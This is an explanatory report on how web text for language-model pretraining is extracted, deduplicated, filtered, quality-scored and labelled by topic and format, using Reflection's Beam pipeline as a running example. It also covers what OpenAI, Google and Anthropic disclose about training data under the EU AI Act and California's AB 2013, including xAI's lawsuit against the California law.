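# How Pretraining Data for Frontier Language Models Is Classified by Source and Scored for Quality

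## What it means to classify and score pretraining data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, or a piece of a word if the word is rare. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The average error over all these predictions is called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

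Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens of text, according to Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which describes the open data pipeline behind the Marin project. Most of that text comes from web crawls, which are bulk copies of public web pages. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a non-profit whose November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed.

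Nobody can read all the pretraining data before a model trains on it, and much of it is menus, spam and duplicates, so developers write programs to sort it. Some programs label each document by properties such as language or topic. Others give it a quality score, which estimates how much the document will help in training. Developers use the labels and scores to decide which text the model trains on and how often. The laboratories with the strongest models publish little about how they do this. Reflection AI, an American company, published more when it released an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026, and Beam's figures give a good idea of the scale.

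### From web page to training text

The first step is to collect the data. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company collected 245 billion raw pages for Beam by combining crawls from outside providers with a selected part of Common Crawl.

A raw page is HTML, the code a browser turns into something readable, and most of it is not prose. In Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the full captures take up 84.78 tebibytes compressed, and the plain text extracted from them takes up 5.84 tebibytes. A program called an extractor tries to separate the page's content from its navigation.

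The choice of text extractor affects which pages survive later filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular extractors over the same pages and applied an identical filtering pipeline to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived filtering did so under more than one extractor. Pooling the three outputs gave up to 71% more tokens (58% after another round of deduplication) at about the same benchmark scores. The choice of extractor mattered most for tables. Models trained partly on table-heavy pages scored 11.9 on a table-reading test with one extractor and 1.6 with another that tends to delete tables. *AICC* (2025) reports a gain of 1.08 percentage points on benchmarks from replacing a rule-based extractor with a small language model and changing nothing else. Reflection wrote its own parser, saying that open-source ones often corrupt or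 drop mathematics and code.

Deduplication comes next, because many web pages repeat the same text and crawlers revisit pages. Of the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, only 0.7 billion were at addresses it had never visited before. Exact deduplication computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each text and keeps one document per hash. For Beam, this cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. Repeated crawls of the same sites can shrink far more. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, deduplication reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts.

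Hashing misses near-copies, since changing a date in a press release changes its hash. To find them, Reflection's pipeline breaks each document into overlapping runs of tokens and condenses these into a signature designed to be similar for similar documents. It then compares the likely matches by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. If two documents are close enough, the pipeline usually keeps the one from the preferred source or the one of higher quality.

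In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the same pool of data at three stages of cleaning. Average benchmark accuracy was 57.2% with raw text, 58.9% after deduplication, and 59.5% after deduplication and quality filtering. The final gain of 0.6 points could be chance, since Li and colleagues saw identical runs vary by 0.7 to 1 point, though with different tests and a model half the size.

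Heuristic filters come next. These are hand-written rules that delete documents based on simple features. One common rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a short list, such as "the", "of" and "and", so it keeps ordinary English prose and deletes a list of part numbers. Another deletes documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat. These rules take little compute and delete a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the two rules separately to a random sample of Common Crawl, and the word-list rule left 50.4% of the tokens while the repetition rule left 45.3%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a cut from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion at this stage, with length rules alone removing about 103 billion.

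Filtering rules written for prose work badly on other kinds of text. Computer code, for example, has many brackets and repeated lines and few uses of the word "the". Reflection found that the standard web filters would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in the technical web pages in its finished corpus, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. The company therefore labelled documents before filtering them. Small classifiers estimated whether each document was about mathematics, code or other science and engineering (STEM), and a language detector divided the rest into English and non-English. Each group had its own filtering rules.

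Developers mostly use quality scores after these steps. A quality classifier, a model small enough to run on billions of documents, scores each one, and developers discard those with low scores. They combine the rest into a training mixture, setting the share of each source, topic and quality level, and may repeat high-scoring documents.

The table follows Beam's text through these steps. The token counts in rows three to six exclude non-English pages, which Reflection processed separately.

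| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Raw HTML pages | 245 billion pages |
| After exact deduplication | 97 billion documents |
| After sorting by domain | 111.0 trillion tokens |
| After removal of near-copies | 52.7 trillion tokens |
| After heuristic filters | 19.5 trillion tokens |
| After quality classifiers | 9.7 trillion tokens |
| Final corpus, with code files, PDFs and non-English text | 13.7 trillion unique tokens |
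| Tokens shown in training, counting repeats | 23.8 trillion tokens |

About 9% of the sorted web tokens passed the classifiers. The corpus grows again near the end because Reflection adds source code from repositories and PDF documents that it converted to text with an image-reading model, even though English web text shrinks further, from 6.7 to 5.5 trillion tokens. Training used each token 1.73 times on average, and the 23.8 trillion training tokens were 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% STEM, 5% web text in other languages and a small remainder.

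### Four meanings of "quality"

When developers talk about a document's quality, they nearly always mean whether training on it makes a model better at whatever they measure. Quality in this sense is easy to confuse with truth, safety, or the publisher's reliability.

How useful a text is for training also depends on how much computation the developer can spend. Mohri and colleagues trained models of many sizes on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over the data. Larger models even gained from added documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. The researchers extrapolate that a full 240-trillion-token crawl would beat a standard filtered version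 at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 300,000 times the computation used to pretrain Beam, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token.

At least one influential quality filter produced scores that did not track whether a text was true. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. That filter was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random crawled text. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in the scores. The test is imprecise because the ratings apply to whole outlets, and low-rated outlets also publish many true stories. Still, a filter that tracked truth even moderately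 well should have shown some difference.

Publisher reliability covers more than whether the articles are true. The company NewsGuard has journalists and editors score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, but also 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines and 7.5 for disclosing who owns and finances it, so it can lose points even if everything it publishes is true. *Yesterday's News* (2024) points out that a good rating makes a false article less likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular article is true.

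Safety concerns what a model might pick up from the text, such as abusive language or instructions for causing harm. A quality classifier should give a high rating to an accurate, well-written report of a massacre from a reliable newspaper, but a classifier for toxic language may well flag it. Parmar and colleagues found this pattern when they labelled more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Their category for sensitive subjects, mostly news about topics such as war and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents, yet such documents can also rate as highly toxic. They suggest that this overlap is why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had made models less accurate.

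### Testing a data choice

Since usefulness is about the effect on a model, the direct way to measure it is to train one. Developers run ablations, in which they train models that are identical except for one thing, in this case the data. Training full-size models to test every candidate filter would take too much compute, so developers use small ones. These tests are useful only if the results also hold for large models.

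Small training runs are an imperfect guide to which corpus will work best for a larger model. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora, three times each with different random starting points. The ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs. That is far better than chance, but still wrong about one time in five for a model less than seven times larger. The results also depend on the settings of the small run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, and found that slightly increasing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) reversed the result. They propose training the small models with a tiny learning rate. Over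 23 corpora, this brought the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model into close agreement with those from a tuned model of 1 billion.

Reflection tests on several sizes at once, an arrangement known as a scaling ladder. The rungs run from about 300 million active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) to 6 billion, below the 23 billion of Beam itself, with the same number of training tokens per parameter throughout. The company first trains the ladder on its existing data, the baseline, and fits a curve to the losses:

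L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here C is the computation spent on training, L is the loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Because b is negative, the loss falls as C grows, and it levels off towards c. A new dataset then gets its own runs. If one of them spends C and reaches a loss L, its compute efficiency is the computation the baseline would have needed for that same loss, divided by what the run actually used:

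CE = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the baseline curve has a = 10, b = −0.5 and c = 2, and a model trained on newly filtered data reaches a loss of 3 after 80 units of computation. Then (L − c)/a is 0.1 and 1/b is −2, so the baseline would need 0.1^(−2) = 100 units to reach the same loss. The compute efficiency is 100/80, or 1.25, which means the model trained on the new data needs a fifth less computation.

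Converting losses to computation makes the results comparable, since a loss difference of 0.01 takes little computation to achieve in a small model but a lot in a large one. Reflection treats any result within 5% of 1 as noise. It accepts a change only if the gain holds across the rungs and the change doesn't harm training stability or later test results.

It is less certain that the fitted curve adds much. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none beat ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. But their largest models had 1 billion parameters, and their target was benchmark accuracy. Reflection instead predicts loss, and it found little signal below half a billion active parameters, a range that includes most of the *DataDecide* models.

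Small runs have another bias, which especially affects comparisons of filters. A large training run uses up the best text and has to repeat it, but a small run doesn't, so a very strict filter looks better in the small run than it would at full size. Reflection corrects for this by shrinking the available data along with the model, so that every smaller run repeats each source about as often as the final run will.

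## What frontier developers disclose about their data sources

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their training data than Reflection does. They name broad types of source on forms that two laws now require and in system cards, the long, mostly safety-related documents that accompany new models. They write a sentence or two about how they choose among the documents they collect.

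The companies take text from the public web, either with their own crawlers or by downloading collections such as Common Crawl. They get private data, such as a publisher's archive, through licences and other deals. They collect what people type into their products, subject to privacy settings, and they pay professionals and crowd workers to write or judge examples. They also use synthetic data generated by other AI models.

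The table compares three documents from 2026: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family), and Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's card doesn't list user conversations among the training data. The table's entry for them comes from the company's privacy policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes.

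| Source | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, plus others it doesn't name | Sectors only, no names | No names |
| Own web crawler | GPTBot | A link to a list of crawlers | ClaudeBot |
| Private data | Partnerships, which may include archives | Educational, scientific and mathematical material | No details |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Products such as Gemini Apps | Inputs and outputs, unless users opt out |
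| Paid human work | Examples of knowledge work by professionals | Data from its workforce | Crowd workers' preferences and safety tests |
| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and unnamed models | Output of Gemini 3 and unnamed models | Output of unnamed models |

The lists cover all of training, so readers can't tell from them how much of the user data or paid work goes into pretraining. Only Google separates the stages. It describes its pretraining data as public web documents, code, images, audio and video, and lists human preferences and worked instructions under later training. OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with that model, but "yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" presumably means only that GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release.

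All three companies mention filtering. OpenAI describes its text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering as steps for public datasets. Google mentions "quality filtering to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability" in answer to a question about copyright opt-outs. Anthropic reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's newer card, which covers those two models, adds nothing meaningful on training.

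None of these developers defines quality. They don't disclose what data they trained their filters on, how much text the filters remove, or how many times they train the model on the documents that remain. Google's "reliability" could refer to trustworthy publishers or to clean files, and Anthropic's "classification" could be by quality, topic, language or harmfulness. OpenAI may choose data for more than capability. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it attributes improvements in alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data", but gives no details.

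### The European Union's summary

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

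Companies must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has six categories of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, data the company crawled, user data, synthetic data and everything else. A company must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data for one medium, such as text. For licensed data, it only has to say whether it used any and tick the media involved, because the rightsholders signed the contracts themselves.

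The rule for crawled websites is much more demanding. A company must list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list would give outsiders their best information about which publishers' content a model was trained on.

As of 7 August 2026, no company had supplied the list of domain names that the public summary form calls for, as far as researchers at Trinity College Dublin could find (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't name any domains either. Instead, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", and Google lists four sectors: educational, government, legal and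 research.

The Commission's wording partly supports the companies, since its notice twice refers to domain names in "summarised narrative form". But the form gives "example.com" as the format and suggests a downloadable file, and the FAQ also says there will be a list, so a list is the more natural reading.

Even a complete list would leave out a lot, because it would cover only sites that the company crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. For pages it got from Common Crawl, the company only has to name Common Crawl. The Dublin researchers complain that most companies don't specify which of its crawls they used, so nobody can look up the pages.

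The form also leaves out most of what happens after collection. The Commission protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as a trade secret. Companies don't have to disclose their training mixture, and the section on removing illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable. A company could therefore complete every mandatory field correctly without mentioning a quality classifier.

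The disclosures of dataset size are nearly as vague. For text, a company picks one of three bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, compared eleven models and found SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard also notes that nobody audits the answers. The Commission's AI Office may check that a company has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the company used a particular work.

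Most of the large companies published their training-data summaries late. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty to publish them took effect, with only a brief description of its data, as Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries from any provider by 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The Commission wants summaries published by the day of release, but the first version of Google's is from July 2026, although Gemini 3 Pro entered the EU market in November 2025.

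By August the Dublin lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. It graded 38 of those it found, using the 242 checks in Blankvoort and colleagues' method. Typical grades were C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. These grades depend on how the researchers read the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. Anyone can confirm that the domain names are missing by opening the summaries, without having to interpret the law.

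### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians, including free ones, and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether copyright protects any of it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether and why they cleaned or processed the data. On paper, this requirement covers data selection in more detail than the EU form does.

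Disclosures under California Civil Code Section 3111 have revealed very little in practice. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve performance and accuracy. It gives the number of data points as "trillions of tokens".

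OpenAI's disclosures under the two laws also give different start dates for its data. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else captured, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

These first disclosures may set the standard. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks many developers were waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first and will base their own statements on theirs. Anthropic may not have put much effort into its disclosure. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues from the disclosure's style that Claude wrote it.

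xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It argues that its choice of data is a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the state forces xAI to publish the secret, the argument goes, it destroys the secret's value and so takes property in breach of the Fifth Amendment. xAI has since added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

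xAI also argues that requiring it to describe Grok's training data violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The company asks for strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. xAI also calls the law too vague to follow.

California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any secret it would have to publish. On the free speech claim, the state argues that the summaries are facts about a product, which courts protect less strongly than other speech. The summaries help consumers choose between AI models, and "that is classic commercial speech", the attorney general wrote in a brief that MLex quotes in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

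On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's law for xAI, finding that the disclosures were probably commercial speech and that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a court will still have to decide the constitutional claims. Transformer reports in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger other AI transparency laws.

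OpenAI's five paragraphs make the trade-secret argument look weak, because a rival seems unlikely to learn much from them. But they also weaken California's case, since consumers can't learn much from them either. xAI's vagueness argument is stronger. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code introduces its list with "including, but not limited to", so developers can't be sure how much detail will satisfy the state. Judge Danielle Forrest raised this at the hearing, asking California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

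### Reasons for inclusion, and sources a model looks up

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a Stanford project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 edition, published before either law was being enforced, similarly found that training data was still among the most opaque areas, especially its properties and how developers acquire it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites this finding but argues that longer lists of contents wouldn't fix the problem.

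Orr objects that a list shows what a developer included but not why. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that developers build datasets by trial and error and then document them as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers don't learn that there were other options, so they can't contest the developer's choices.

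Reflection's experience supports Orr. Standard web filters would have deleted most of the content of its technical pages, so two companies could truthfully list the same websites and train on very different text. A list is still enough for a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied a particular site, but someone studying why a model knows little about rural India also needs the reasons.

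Lists of training data also leave out whatever a model looks up later. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, distinguish between training and retrieval as routes by which sources reach an AI system's answers. In retrieval, the system searches for current pages while answering and adds them to the text the model reads. Paywalls, blocks on crawlers and commercial deals can affect the two routes differently, so a model may look up sources it never trained on. The quality scores used in pretraining don't apply to retrieved pages.

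A chatbot citing a newspaper is not evidence that the developer trained on it, and a deal with the publisher isn't proof either. OpenAI writes that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to non-public archives, or both. The EU form doesn't require companies to disclose retrieved data unless the model learns from it, although the Commission accepts that such data can strongly influence answers. Google gives website owners a single control, Google-Extended, that covers both training and some uses of retrieval.

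### What open pipelines reveal about closed ones

Reflection, the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and the Marin project publish much of what the forms leave out, including their filters, how much text each step removes and the experiments behind their choices. Closed laboratories may not do the same things.

It is fair to assume that closed developers follow the same general sequence of steps as open developers. OpenAI, like the open developers, names Common Crawl as a source and lists deduplication and quality filtering. The web is also so large that developers have little choice but to sort it automatically, with methods that use little compute.

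The figures in open reports may not apply to closed companies. Mohri and colleagues found that the best amount of filtering depends on a developer's computing budget, so OpenAI may keep a far larger or smaller share of its web text than Reflection does. The closed companies also have private archives and millions of users' conversations, which may change how much web text they need. The open reports also don't show which publishers a closed company favours, or how it weighs usefulness against safety.

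If xAI is right that data choices are valuable because they are secret, closed laboratories have the most reason to hide what they do differently. Open pipelines would then be least reliable as a guide to the methods that give those laboratories an advantage.

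## Ranking websites and labelling documents by subject and format

A crawler, the program that downloads web pages, can fetch only some of the addresses on its list, so its operator has to decide which sites to visit first and how many pages to take from each. Before any program analyses the text, developers can also exclude sites by name or accept only text with certain licences. Once they have the text, they can label each document by subject and format, and use the labels to decide which quality rules apply to it.

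An early shortcut was to let social media users pick the pages. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma" (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). It took the votes as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or at least funny. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents, which is tiny by current standards. Reflection had some 12,000 times as many for Beam, even after removing exact duplicates.

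### Ranking sites by their links

Common Crawl chooses pages mainly by how sites link to each other. It scores each host, meaning a site name such as en.wikipedia.org, by its harmonic centrality. The score is high if many other hosts lead to this one in a few clicks. For a host x, the formula is

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum is over every other host y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A host adds zero if no chain of links leads from it to x.

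Suppose the web had only four sites. A blog links to a newspaper, the newspaper links to a university, and a forum also links to the university. The newspaper and the forum are each one link from the university and the blog is two links away, so the university scores 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5. The newspaper scores 1 because only the blog links to it. The blog and the forum score 0, regardless of the quality of their writing, because nothing links to them.

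Common Crawl uses these scores to guide which hosts it visits and how many pages it takes from each. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested whether this finds text useful for training. Ostendorff works at the Common Crawl Foundation, so this is partly a study of the organisation's own crawler. The main sample has 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts, from a crawl in early 2024. Ostendorff scored every page with ten classifiers, six that estimate how useful a page is for pretraining and four that detect topics such as medicine.

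Depending on the classifier, 43% to 62% of the variance in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host. At 100%, all pages on a host would have the same score. Knowing the host therefore helps predict a page's score, but it can't replace assessing the page itself.

Ostendorff then simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Visiting hosts in order of centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them in random order. A hypothetical "oracle" crawler, given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance, collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also made the crawl less varied, reaching hosts under 223 top-level domains (endings such as .org or .de), compared with 422 for random order.

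Language partly explains this poor result. Two classifiers trained on English text had opposite biases. The classifier from DCLM, an open data project, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. NVIDIA's Nemotron quality classifier gave non-English hosts 0.37 and English hosts 0.49.

DCLM's bias makes its overall correlation with centrality misleading. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlation between centrality and DCLM's scores was slightly positive among English hosts (0.06) and non-English hosts (0.02), but negative when Ostendorff pooled them (−0.08). This can happen if English hosts are more central and DCLM gives them lower scores. Language doesn't fully explain why centrality was a weak guide, because even among English hosts the highest correlation for any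 of the ten classifiers was 0.24.

### Sampling a site before crawling it

A few pages from the site itself are a better guide to its quality. Ostendorff took three pages from each host and compared the share of high-scoring pages among them with the share among the host's other pages. The rank correlation was 0.53, and using five pages raised it only to 0.57. Ostendorff therefore proposes fetching and scoring three pages from every host, then crawling the best-scoring hosts in full.

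In simulations with small crawling budgets, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because selection matters less when a crawler can fetch nearly everything. Crawling central hosts more deeply, which is similar to what Common Crawl does, was only slightly better than uniform crawling.

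Common Crawl's real crawls show the same mismatch. For each of 5.65 million hosts in one 2024 crawl, Ostendorff compared the share of known pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of those fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was −0.08. Ostendorff estimates that this crawl missed 58 million good pages, 62% of them on 6.5% of the hosts. Many of the missed pages were on national and regional news sites and in scholarly archives.

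The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. At 1,000 tokens per page, the missing pages would hold about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the unique tokens in Beam's corpus, so the loss from a single crawl is small for a developer with a corpus that large. The losses could add up over Common Crawl's more than 100 crawls, but Ostendorff hasn't measured how often the same pages are missing. Common Crawl also samples the web for many kinds of users, not specifically to collect training data.

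In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated a crawler that scores each page it discovers with the DCLM classifier and follows links from the highest-scoring pages first. This helps because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. From a stored collection of 900 million English pages, they gathered 20 million with each crawling method they compared and trained a 411-million-parameter model on each set.

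The model trained on pages selected by Craw4LLM reached 95% of the benchmark score of a model trained on pages from the top-rated tenth of the whole collection. Random crawling reached 78%, and fetching the pages with the most incoming links first reached 70%. Prioritizing pages by links was therefore worse than crawling at random, as Ostendorff also found with the DCLM classifier.

Yu and colleagues estimate that Craw4LLM needs only 21% as many pages as a link-based crawler for the same result. However, it has to download each page before scoring it, and many of the pages it scores never enter the dataset. The figure is 48% when those pages are included. Sampling three pages per host needs far less scoring, but it can't separate good pages from bad ones on the same host.

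Both studies simulated crawls on pages that had already been collected, so the crawlers couldn't discover anything new. Ostendorff also didn't train any models, so it isn't certain that the extra high-scoring pages would improve one. Across 462,494 documents in many languages, DCLM's scores had a correlation of −0.46 with those of the Nemotron quality classifier, so a crawler guided by one would skip many pages that the other rates highly. A developer who later gets a better classifier can filter stored pages again, but can't recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

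### Blocklists and licences

Developers exclude some sites entirely, using blocklists that sort sites into categories such as pornography, gambling or malware. This works well if the whole site is spam, but less well for a blogging platform with thousands of authors, since about half of the variation in quality scores is between pages on the same host.

Licences are another reason to accept or reject a source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. The paper counts a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose. This includes the Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution and the MIT licence for software, but excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

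The licence shown with a text can be wrong, because people sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering", and they left out several collections whose licence information they didn't trust. A dataset's licence can also be misleading, because some large web corpora have an open licence that covers the collection but not the documents in it, which still belong to their authors.

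The researchers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with Creative Commons markers. This produced many false matches, because a copyrighted article may credit one openly licensed photograph. They then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most content and kept only those where the licence covered everything. Web pages made up about 3% of the final corpus by size, and code more than 60%.

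A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on this corpus for a trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on code and academic knowledge but weaker on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, in which case selecting text by licence also changed which subjects the model learned about.

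The corpus is also small. To train a second model on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most of the benchmarks.

### Topics and formats

To notice gaps like these, developers need to know what their documents are about. Site names are little help because there are so many. In a sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,500 domain names with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. The paper's system, WebOrganizer, labels each page by its content instead.

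WebOrganizer gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, such as health, religion or software development, and the format is the kind of text, such as a news article, a product page, a tutorial or a user review. A research paper on contract law would have "Crime & Law" as its topic and "Academic Writing" as its format. "Legal Notices" is a format for texts such as privacy policies and terms of service.

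Written rules decide where a page goes when categories overlap. For example, health insurance counts as finance, and nutritional science counts as health. Wettig and colleagues drafted a set of categories, had a large language model sort sample pages into them, and revised the categories that caused problems. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.

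A page's topic reveals little about its format. On a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the two sets of labels was about 0.10. When a program grouped similar documents without predefined categories, the groups overlapped much more with topics (0.46) than with formats (0.13), so a developer who relied on them would mostly miss the differences in format.

The labels let developers change how much of each kind of text a model reads. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. The predicted mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, had much more science, history and health, and more academic writing. The one for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, had more hobbies, fashion and tutorials. A page about repairing a fence might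 therefore help a model on HellaSwag but hardly at all on MMLU.

A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 54.6% on nine tests when trained on a mixture chosen for both subject and format, compared with 51.6% on the original mixture. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that estimates educational value, gave 54.2%. Keeping the chosen mixture and using the classifier to pick the highest-scoring documents within each category gave 56.2%.

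Some of a quality filter's benefit comes from changing the mixture of topics and formats. To measure this, the researchers copied the proportions of topics and formats in FineWeb-Edu's selection but picked documents at random within each category. This gave 84% of the filter's average gain, so much of what FineWeb-Edu measures as quality seems to be subject and format. The same method gave only 35% of the gain for the DCLM classifier, which suggests that its benefit comes more from choosing between documents of the same kind. These percentages are rough, since the full gains were only 2.6 points for FineWeb-Edu and 3.5 for DCLM.

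Other developers use more detailed labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a corpus of 23.6 billion documents with labels in twelve categories. The subject codes follow a public-domain system similar to the Dewey Decimal System used in libraries, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Other labels cover the type of page, the education level it assumes, the depth of its reasoning and whether it is technically correct. Two labels record problems from collecting the page, such as missing text. Developers can find advanced chemistry pages, for example, with a short database query instead of spending weeks training a chemistry classifier.

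Alibaba labelled most of the data behind its Qwen3 models, more than 30 trillion tokens, by educational value, field, domain and safety, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). After testing on small models, it used the labels to set the training mixture at the level of individual documents, whereas earlier methods set it by source or domain.

### Training a small model to label the web

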